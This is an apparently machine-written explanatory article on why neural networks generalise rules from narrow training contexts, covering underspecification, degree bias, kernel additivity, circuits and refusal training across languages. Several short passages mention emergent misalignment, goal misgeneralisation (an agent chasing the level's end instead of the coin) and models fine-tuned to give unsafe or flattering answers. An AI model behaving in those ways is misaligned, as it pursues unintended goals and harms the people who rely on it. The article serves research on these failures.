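# How neural networks generalise learned rules from limited training contexts

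## The problem: many rules fit the same training examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A trained network can usually handle inputs that were not among those examples, an ability called generalisation. The examples often come from a narrow set of circumstances, such as one language, one topic or one way of laying out a question. Networks often apply what they learned to circumstances that training never included, but they also often fail to. Researchers only partly understand why networks succeed or fail at this, and most of the evidence about what happens inside them comes from small networks or from models whose weights are public.

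Language models that learn to refuse harmful requests are an example. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, from which other developers had removed the habit of refusing. They trained each model on 2,889 harmful requests in English, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which raised the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. They then tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve European languages. Averaged over the languages, the smaller model gave harmful answers 59.4% of the time before training and 2.5% afterwards. In Slovenian, which was not in the training set, its rate fell from 58.2% to 2.1%. The larger model improved less evenly. Its average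 fell from 67.9% to 5.1%, but it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian.

The original Llama models already refused in many languages, so the English examples may have restored that behaviour rather than taught a new one that spread across languages. This cannot fully explain the result, because *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reports a similar effect in models without such a history, though on the different task of continuing a text without abuse.

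### Why the result needs explaining

The 2,889 training examples fit the rule "decline harmful requests", but they fit other rules just as well. One is "decline harmful requests written in English". Another is "decline these 2,889 requests", which is memorisation. Because every request in the set was harmful, the examples also fit "decline everything". The smaller model's scores on ordinary English writing tasks hardly changed, which suggests it did not learn this last rule.

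The replies were ambiguous too. Every refusal in the training set was in English, so a model could learn either to decline or to decline specifically in English. The two Llama models learned different rules from the same data. After the English training, the smaller one answered only 23.4% of Slovak requests in Slovak, down from 73.8%, while the larger one almost always answered in the language of the question.

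D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem a precise form. Let P be the distribution that supplies the training examples, and let ℓ(f(X), Y) measure how wrong a model f is on an input X whose correct output is Y. The risk of f is its average error on P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

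A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low risk. The usual test on held-out examples does not help distinguish them, because those examples also come from P.

Suppose a toy model is trained to decline harmful requests using only English examples. Let h be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not, let e be 1 if it is in English and 0 if not, and let the model compute a score for declining, s = ah + be + c(h × e), with weights a, b and c. Harmful English requests, with a target score of 1, require a + b + c = 1. Harmless English requests, with a target of 0, require b = 0. Together these give a + c = 1, which infinitely many pairs of a and c satisfy. A harmful request in Slovenian has h = 1 and e = 0, so its score is a, which the training examples don't determine. The model declines harmful requests in every language if a = 1 but only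 in English if a = 0, and more English examples would not rule out either value.

In an underspecified problem, the intended rule and its rivals fit the training examples equally well, and small accidents can decide which one a network learns. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing choices as arbitrary as the random seed, the resulting models had equal held-out scores but behaved visibly differently on specially designed tests. This differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts that improve a model's score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped on the training images, so a model without the shortcut would have scored worse.

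A rule that fits the training examples can also differ from the intended rule without being a narrower or wider version of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this kind of failure from ordinary incompetence because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, as it was in the cases from other domains that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

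Because many rules fit the same training examples, something besides the data must determine which one a network learns. Researchers call this inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### Too narrow, as intended, too far

A rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs that one can state briefly and apply to new inputs. A context is the set of circumstances in which the rule applies, such as the language, topic, format or particular words of an input. An input is in-distribution if training included inputs of its kind, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For the refusal training above, a new English request for help with fraud is in-distribution, even if that exact sentence never appeared in training, but its Slovenian translation is out-of-distribution. These labels depend on which training one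 means. Both Llama models could already write Slovenian, so the language was hardly new to them overall.

A rule that a network learned in one context can stay too narrow, spread as far as its developers intended, or spread too far. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, produced the whole range with one harmless lesson. They trained a model to mention goblins in its answers, always under the same system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question, and repeated this for 15 different system prompts. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblins turned up under other prompts too. With some other prompts they stayed where they were. With three more behaviours and a second model, this made 120 trained models, and for each Zhao and colleagues computed a narrowness score:

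Δ = (rate of the behaviour under the training prompt) − (average rate under the other prompts).

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A large Δ means that the behaviour stayed in the training context, while a small Δ means that it spread to other contexts, provided the model learned it at all.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental version of the experiment. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The mentions were still concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Some of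 the later spread was probably copying, since outputs that mentioned goblins ended up in the next model's training data.

Whether a given spread counts as success depends on what the developers wanted, and nothing in the network distinguishes wanted spread from unwanted spread. Developers may want refusals to carry over to Slovenian but not want mentions of goblins to carry over to tax advice, yet the same mechanism might produce both. The most worrying case of spreading too far is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes a model behave badly far outside that domain.

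Spread is also a matter of degree, and a badly trained model can pass for a narrow one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and counted such answers on others. For each pair of topics the two rates lay close to a single line,

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

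where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly slid a model along the line. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were rougher, especially for unsafe answers. Still, the lesson for reading experiments is clear enough: a method that halves the unwanted spread may only have halved the learning.

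### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position: a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers take their input. If x is the stream at one position, a typical layer performs two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

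x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step consists of several parallel attention heads and is the only step that moves information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted values to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Li and colleagues write its output as a sum over neurons, Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x′) vⱼ, where σ is a fixed non-linear function. Neuron j becomes active when the stream matches its pattern kⱼ, and then adds a multiple of its vector vⱼ. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one score per possible token, the logits, and converts these into probabilities for the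 next token.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss (L). For language models, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight w and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. Developers first train the model on a very large and varied body of text (pretraining), then on smaller and more specific data (fine-tuning). The refusal training was fine-tuning, with a loss based on pairs of answers.

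The loss in the refusal training contained no term for Slovenian, but the model processes Slovenian and English with the same weights. Each update on an English example therefore also slightly changed how the model would respond to a Slovenian one. A lookup table with a separate entry for each request would not have this side effect. Shared weights make transfer possible, but they do not determine its direction or extent.

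### Features, circuits and how to test them

A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the residual stream. "This text is in Slovenian" and "this request is harmful" could both be features. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge means that one node reads what another wrote to the residual stream. A higher-level circuit works on abstract variables or concepts, so it can serve many contexts. Suppose that early layers turn harmful requests in any language into one common feature, and that later layers produce a refusal whenever that feature is present. English examples that strengthen the later part would then change behaviour in all languages, which would not happen if each language had its own refusal circuit.

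To find out which of these a model contains, researchers intervene on it. The bluntest method is ablation: overwrite the output of a component with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and see what breaks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an objection to both, that they push the network into states it would hardly reach on its own. Activation patching uses values from a real input instead. It takes three runs, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out as follows:

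1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as a harmful request, and store all activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial property, such as a harmless request of the same length.
3. Repeat one of the runs with a single component's activation copied from the other, and measure how far the output moves, for instance in the logit of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure".

Copying a component's corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying its clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can assemble a circuit by repeating these tests edge by edge, working backwards from the output. With n prompts and k components, this takes on the order of n × k runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching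 requires less computation. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output measure, which gives a linear estimate for all components at once.

Researchers have to intervene on a network's components as well as record their activity, because a component can be active without affecting the output. A head may respond to every harmful request in every language and still have no influence on the refusal. Ablation can also mislead, by making an important head look unimportant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes backup heads that take over when a researcher removes the main one. In one measurement they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the main head looked less than a third as important as it was. According to the same guide, patching results hold only for the kind of prompts tested, so a refusal circuit found with English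 prompts is evidence only about refusals in English.

Circuits that look different may still use the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small open models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but they worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected the difference in networks that the team had trained to use separate components for two rules.

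Zhao and colleagues used patching to study the goblin habit. One layer at a time, they restored the activations the model would have had before fine-tuning, either at the system-prompt tokens or at the tokens that open the model's reply, which are the same in every context. Where the habit had stayed narrow, restoring the activations at the system-prompt tokens removed much of it. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, where the habit had spread, restoring them at the reply's opening tokens had a larger effect.

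### The accounts on offer

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how a network learns one of the many rules that fit its training examples. Some of these can be true together, such as a claim about what training favours and a claim about the circuits it produces.

- Work on inductive bias asks which of the fitting rules gradient descent tends to reach, and why.
- Work on memorised and general solutions asks why a network that has already fitted its examples by rote would later switch to a rule.
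- Studies of training variety ask how many different contexts a network needs before the general rule wins.
- Research on circuits that operate on variables asks how a network can apply a rule to words it never saw in that role.
- Research on shared circuits asks whether different languages and formats pass through the same components, so that a change made in one shows up in the others.
- Accounts of fine-tuning as a shift in an existing representation ask how a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere, sometimes for the worse.

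## Which rule training selects when the data do not decide

In the toy refusal model, the score was s = ah + be + c(h × e), and the English examples fixed only b = 0 and a + c = 1. Many pairs of a and c fit those examples, but gradient descent ends at one of them. Because e is 1 in every English example, h and h × e are equal throughout training, so a and c receive the same gradient. If both start at zero, they stay equal, and training stops at a = c = ½. A harmful request in Slovenian then scores ½, halfway between the 1 it would get under the rule for all languages and the 0 it would get under the rule for English only.

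This result changes if the network represents h × e weakly, as r(h × e) with r below 1. The gradient for c is then r times as large as before, and each unit of c adds only r times as much to the score, so the two terms share the total in the ratio 1 : r². With r = 0.1, a harmful Slovenian request scores 0.99. The training examples are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how strongly the network represents each candidate term before training starts. Much of the theory of inductive bias consists of working this out for particular architectures.

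### Generalisation on the unseen

The cleanest theory of this kind concerns functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) extend their 2023 conference paper on what a network learns about inputs that training leaves out completely. They call these inputs the unseen domain, U. The network is trained on every input outside U and fits them all exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of examples can explain its mistakes. Its average loss on U depends only on which of the many functions that fit the training data it learns.

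To compare those functions, Abbe and colleagues write each one as a sum of products of its inputs. Every function f of d such inputs has exactly one expression of this form, the Fourier–Walsh expansion:

f(x) = Σ_T f̂(T) χ_T(x), where χ_T(x) is the product of the inputs xᵢ with i in T.

The sum runs over all subsets T of the d inputs. The coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x)χ_T(x) over all 2^d possible values of x, and the degree of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies together. A function's degree profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from degree d down to degree 0. Of two functions, the one with the smaller entry at the first place where their profiles differ has the lower profile. An interpolator is any function that fits every training example. Exactly one interpolator has the lowest profile, and it is called the min-degree interpolator.

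The simplest case is training in a single context. Let x₁ be +1 for English and −1 for any other language, and let every training example be in English. On these examples x₁x₂ equals x₂, and x₂ has the lower degree, so the min-degree interpolator drops x₁ wherever it occurs. It is then correct in every language if the true rule is x₂, but wrong on every non-English input if the true rule is x₁x₂, which reverses outside English. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the min-degree interpolator never depends on a variable that stayed fixed in training, so it cannot match a target that depends on one. A network with this bias would apply what it learned in all other contexts, including those where its developers did not want it to.

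### The majority example

Abbe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a vote among three people, in which each vote is +1 or −1 and the correct output is the majority. Its expansion is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. At least one of them is then always +1, which means (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0 on every training example. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and multiplying by x₃ gives

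x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃.

The right-hand side has degree 2, so it can replace the only term of degree 3 without changing the output on any training example. The result is the min-degree interpolator:

g(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

The majority function has the degree profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0), and g has (0, ½, 3/2, 0). The profile of g is lower because its first entry is 0 rather than ¼, even though the squared coefficients of g add up to 2 and those of the majority function only to 1. On the unseen domain, x₁ = x₂ = −1, so g becomes ½(−2 + 2x₃ + 2x₃) = −1 + 2x₃.

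| Votes of 1 and 2 | Vote of 3 | Majority | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | either | +1 | +1 |
| one +1, one −1 | x₃ | x₃ | x₃ |
| both −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| both −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, g has the wrong sign. The sign of g follows the rule "voter 3 decides, unless voters 1 and 2 both vote +1". This rule fits all the training data, but no one who knew the task was about voting would propose it.

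Abbe and colleagues also trained networks on this task, adding 37 irrelevant inputs to the three votes and drawing 32,768 examples from the permitted combinations. They tried four architectures, including a transformer, and none learned the majority function, even though that function, unlike g, treats the three voters alike.

### What is proved and what is only observed

The main proof concerns random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values:

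f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Training changes only the output weights aᵢ. If they start at zero, gradient descent reaches the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squares Σ aᵢ². The random weights wᵢ have a typical size of 1/√d. A product of k inputs enters a hidden unit only through a product of k such weights, so its squared strength there is about d^(−k). The weaker a term is in the hidden units, the larger the output weights the network needs to express it, and the solution that gradient descent finds is roughly the one that minimises

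Σ_T f̂(T)² d^|T|,

where |T| is the degree of the term. As d grows, even a small amount of degree 3 costs more than any fixed amount of degree 2. This is the ratio 1 : r² of the toy model again, with r² = 1/d for each extra input in a product. If the constants are equal and d = 15, a rule that ignores a fixed context receives 15/16 of the total and the rule tied to that context 1/16.

Abbe and colleagues proved that the learned function approaches the min-degree interpolator as N and d grow without limit, provided the target depends on a fixed number of inputs and the activation function σ is suitable. The bias toward low degree is weaker with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. In one test with x₀ fixed at 1, the ReLU model replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂ but gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients.

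In a linear network, an input that is always 1 acts like an added constant, which the network can store either in the weights attached to that input or in a separate constant at the output. When all weights start tiny, the output constant has a gradient of ordinary size, while the other weights have tiny gradients. The output constant therefore grows first and leaves almost nothing for the weights on the fixed input to fit. Abbe and colleagues proved this for two kinds of linear network, one with separate chains of weights for each input and one with two fully connected layers, and conjectured that it holds for deeper ones.

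The evidence for transformers is only experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with bidirectional attention on functions of 15 inputs. When the target was x₀x₁ and the training data left out the case where both are −1, the transformer learned a function close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 instead of +1 on the missing case. Another target stayed the same when the 15 inputs were shifted cyclically, but the learned function did not. Adding a penalty for outputs that changed when the inputs changed places reduced the error on the unseen domain from 8.14 to 0.95, so a developer who knows which symmetry the rule should have can partly correct the bias.

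In language models, unlike these transformers, each position attends only to earlier ones, and this can affect which rule training selects. Suppose the target is xᵢxⱼ and xᵢ is always 1 in training. Every solution then has the form (1 − α)xⱼ + αxᵢxⱼ, where α is the leakage, the share that stays tied to the fixed input. With one-directional attention and no position information, α for the target x₀x₁ was 0.55 when x₀ was fixed and −0.02 when x₁ was fixed. Most other placements gave little leakage, and with position information the largest value was 0.17. Ordinary multi-layer perceptrons also showed leakage, more so at high learning rates. A transformer also nearly recovered a product of four inputs when those four were its only inputs.

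The theorem also requires inputs that take only two values, whereas words can take thousands. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give a counterexample with three or more values per input. The target is the constant 1, and x₁ is always 1 in training. A random features model with σ(x) = (1 + x)² learns (2/5)x₁ + 3/5 instead of the constant, so at x₁ = −1 it outputs 1/5. Transformers trained on inputs of this kind sometimes learned the min-degree function and sometimes one of higher degree. The theorem holds again if the input values are spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane, or if the random weights are very small, but neither condition describes how language models represent words.

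The goblin experiments are also hard to reconcile with a pure min-degree bias. The system prompt never varied during training, so a min-degree learner would have mentioned goblins under every prompt. In fact, whether the habit spread to other prompts depended on which prompt was used in training. A distinctive prompt may produce strong features of its own, which then receive a larger share of the credit, as in the toy model with r close to 1. The random-features theory cannot test this explanation because it treats all of a network's inputs alike.

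### Models that add up familiar combinations

A related theory of kernel models makes fewer assumptions about the number of inputs and their values. These models keep a fixed internal representation and train only the readout from it. Their output for a new input x is a weighted sum of x's similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ). Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights behave approximately like kernel models because their internal representations barely change during training.

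Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied inputs made of separate components, such as a colour and a shape. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. With two components, write κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ for the similarity of inputs that share none, one or both. If the pair (z₁, z₂) never occurred in training, every training example shares at most one component with it, and the output is

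f(z₁, z₂) = κ₀ Σᵢ aᵢ + (κ₁ − κ₀)[A(z₁) + B(z₂)],

where A(z₁) adds up the aᵢ of all training examples that contain z₁, and B(z₂) does the same for z₂. The model can memorise any output for a pair that it has seen. For a new pair it can only add one number for each component.

When there are more than two components, it also adds a number for every partial combination that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity, and their theorem holds for every training set and every target.

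Adding two scores is enough for some useful rules. "Decline if the request is harmful" needs a score for harm and none for language. The model can also decide which of two items ranks higher by subtracting one rank from the other. But a sum of separate scores cannot decide whether two items belong to the same group. Let A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, with output +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". If f is a sum of separate scores for the two items, then f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B). The correct outputs would make the left side +2 and the right side −2, so the model must get at least one of these pairs wrong if it saw none of them in training. For the same reason, a sum cannot represent exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. It cannot represent multiplication either.

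One excluded case is closely related to transfer between contexts. Suppose two cues both mean "judge by the first feature", and some values of this feature occurred in training only with the first cue. A system that had learned that the cues are equivalent could apply the rule to those values under the second cue. A conjunction-wise additive model cannot, because it has no number for the new combination of cue and value and cannot reuse the one for the first cue.

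Even on additive tasks such models can choose the wrong sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways in which this happens. In the first, the model learns to add hidden values between −4 and 4 from all pairs in which at least one value belongs to a chosen set of p values. Its answer to a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

provided that the values average zero. Here S measures how strongly the representation encodes single components as opposed to whole pairs, and its maximum is ½. With S = 0.4 and training pairs that all contain a zero (p = 1), m is 2/3, so the model answers 4 when the new pair is 3 and 3. Part of its fit to the training data came from memorising whole pairs, and this part is missing for a new pair. A representation with S = ½ encodes only the single components and gives m = 1.

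The second failure is a shortcut. The task is to sort inputs into category 1 or 2, using the first feature in context 1 and the second feature in context 2. Training leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Of the three remaining kinds of feature combination, two belong to category 1 in context 1, and two belong to category 2 in context 2. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training data right by always answering 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2, and memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on the combinations that training left out. When training left out fewer combinations, the shortcut was less accurate on the training data, and most models found the correct rule.

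Lippl and Stachenfeld tested how much of this applies to networks that do change their internal representations. They trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on versions of the tasks made from pictures of digits and objects. A purely additive formula predicted the outputs well. The networks underestimated new sums in proportion to their size, and they scored below chance on the hardest version of the context task. The results matched the predicted pattern but not the exact numbers, because the strength of the single components changed during training.

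The restriction on "same group" does not apply to networks that learn their features. Such networks, which start with small weights, generalised correctly on this task, while otherwise similar networks with large initial weights failed, as the theory predicts. In the successful networks, hidden units had learned identical weights for all items in a group. A unit that responded to the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) therefore also responded to (A, C), which was absent from training. A convolutional network trained on pictures of digits generalised correctly only when the two digits were some distance apart, and not at all when they were side by side.

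Networks that keep their initial representation are therefore limited to additive solutions, while feature-learning networks have a strong tendency toward them. They seem to find an additive solution when one exists, even if it is a shortcut. When none exists, they can sometimes build a representation in which equivalent items look the same.

### Counting the weights that implement a rule

The accounts so far follow gradient descent through simple networks. Another account starts from volume: if many more settings of the weights implement one rule than another, a learner that samples among well-fitting settings will usually land on the first. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, turns this into a formula for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives each setting w a probability proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)), where φ is the distribution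 before training, n the number of examples and L the average training loss. The total for a region of settings is Z, and the free energy of that region is F = −log Z. For large n,

F ≈ nL₀ + λ log n,

where L₀ is the lowest training loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the loss rises around that minimum. Regions with lower free energy are more probable.

The second term comes from the volume of weights whose loss is close to the minimum, L₀. Near the minimum, the share of the region where the loss is within ε of L₀ shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. With n examples, differences in loss smaller than about 1/n hardly affect the probabilities, so the effective volume is n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. For example, if a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 on an interval of width 0.02, and λ is ½.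 If the loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter, so the interval widens to 0.2, and λ is ¼. In an ordinary statistical model with d independent parameters, λ is d/2, but in neural networks many changes to the weights cancel out, so λ can be much smaller.

The formula describes a trade-off between fit and volume. Suppose one rule has a training loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while another fits perfectly with λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 79 and 345, so the first rule is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, they are about 1,115 and 576, so the second is more probable. If both rules fit perfectly, the one with the smaller λ is more probable, and the difference in free energy grows with log n.

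This is an attractive explanation of why a network with millions of spare weights need not learn an overly complicated rule, but it has serious gaps as an explanation of transfer between contexts. Both L and λ describe the loss on the training distribution, so the formula doesn't account for behaviour in Slovenian when all the examples are in English. An English-only rule could well have the smaller λ. A plainer problem is that λ can be the same for every rule that fits the data, as it is in the toy refusal model. The weights that fit perfectly form the line b = 0, a + c = 1. Everywhere on this line the loss rises in two directions and stays flat in the third, so λ = 1 for the universal rule, the English-only rule and every mixture of them. The choice between them then depends on the distribution φ.

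Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian sampling because it follows one path from its starting point and may stop without ever visiting the largest region. For large networks, researchers can estimate λ only near weights that training has already found, so λ is more useful for describing a trained network than for predicting which rule a new one will learn.

### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

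"Simple" needs a definition in the common summary of these results, that networks tend to learn simple functions and true rules tend to be simple, because measures of simplicity disagree. The product of 15 inputs is about as short as a rule can be, yet it has the highest possible degree. If training includes only inputs with few −1s, the min-degree interpolator is a longer formula of lower degree that fails on the rest. With three inputs and at most one −1, for example, it learns x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 instead of x₁x₂x₃, which gives −5 instead of −1 when all three are −1. Abbe and colleagues describe the min-degree bias as a form of Occam's razor, but suggest that a bias towards symmetry or short descriptions would often be better for reasoning tasks.

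A preference for short descriptions has its own trouble. Its main support is a theorem about learners that return the shortest rule consistent with n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of such a rule on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

(|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where |f| is the length in bits of the true rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.7%. The guarantee stops at the edge of the training distribution. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a small example. The true rule accepts a string if it consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones. Among all strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. "Accept 01 and 0011" fits these data perfectly and may well be shorter than a program that counts, so a learner that prefers short rules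 can choose it and reject every longer string of the right form.

Yang and colleagues show how the same thing can happen in models that write out their reasoning. In an ordinary chain of thought, a model writes all intermediate steps into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh text and passes back only the answer. The whole-text model can represent the recursive rule with little added complexity, but it can also use clues from outside the subproblem, such as a nearby value that happened to equal the answer throughout training. They prove that if some whole-text rule fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses the subproblem alone, then it must give a wrong answer to at least one subproblem from the training data when given that subproblem by itself. Otherwise, it would also fit when applied to isolated subproblems,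 and so would be shorter than the shortest rule that does, which is a contradiction.

Yang and colleagues trained two 6-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions whose answers are single digits. One read the whole text, and the other read only the current subproblem. The training texts were up to 595 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Length relative to the training limit | Subproblem only | Whole text |
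|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| more than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Within the training range the two models perform equally well, but at twice that length the whole-text model does about as well as guessing a digit. This fits the theorem but does not prove that a shortcut caused the collapse. Transformers often fail on texts longer than those in training because of how they represent position, and the recursive model mostly avoids such texts. Its accuracy fell in the last row, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. The theorem applies to an ideal learner that finds the shortest rule, which gradient descent may not do. Still, it shows that even a perfect preference for short rules does not guarantee learning the true rule.

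*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports an experiment with the opposite outcome. Gray trained small transformers to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update together in steps. Each cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray left the output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the training loss wherever that pattern occurred. Flipping any single cell of a pattern reverses the output, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite output. Gray proved that methods based on similarity, including nearest neighbours and several kernel methods, must therefore get the missing output wrong. The min-degree interpolator also gets it wrong. With values of ±1, it can remove the degree-3 term only by outputting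 −7 times the correct value on the missing pattern.

Some of the transformers nevertheless inferred the missing part of the rule. With 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. Gray then trained for 220 passes on patterns where runs had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Fitting a formula to the outputs of two fully successful networks confirmed that they computed XOR. The transformers also succeeded in all ten runs on each of two more complicated rules, in which each cell depends on five cells and Gray hid 8 of the 32 patterns.

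The explanation is that Gray trained the networks to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the next input. A wrong value for the missing pattern therefore caused errors one step later, in places that counted towards the loss. When Gray trained networks on one of the five-cell rules to predict only one step, none of ten runs succeeded, and accuracy on the hidden patterns was 63.1%, about what always giving the most common answer would achieve. When Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 between steps, which makes the gradient less exact, one of ten runs succeeded. Gray also used a system of equations to check whether the data determined the hidden outputs, and found that two steps determined them uniquely but one did not.

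This refutes the idea that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. It is much weaker evidence about simplicity, because the multi-step data did determine the answer and the networks only had to use indirect evidence to find it. In the single-step version, where the data left the answer open, the networks did not learn the true rule. A second test supports the same conclusions. Gray trained transformers on chains of two logical or shifting operations and held out one of the 49 possible pairs. The transformers did better on the missing pair than the similarity-based methods, but their accuracy fell by roughly half when the training data left out the intermediate results.

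Planetary motion can test whether a network that predicts well has learned the underlying law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived them from a force that falls with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the positions of planets in many simulated solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces, but its predictions were poor. The formula that Vafa and colleagues found to describe those predictions made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

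They conclude that the network had learned shortcuts suited to its original task. Those shortcuts may have been good ones, because a planet's next position follows from the shape of its ellipse and its place on it, so a network can predict it without computing a force. Newton's law would have been a shorter description of the whole subject, including forces, but training rewarded only the prediction of positions. Some trace of the law could still exist inside the network, because the experiment tests what the network can readily use after a little fine-tuning.

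## How a general circuit replaces memorised answers

Some networks learn the rule long after they have memorised every answer in their training set, even though they have almost no loss left to reduce. Their accuracy on new examples then rises from near chance to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Power and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks.

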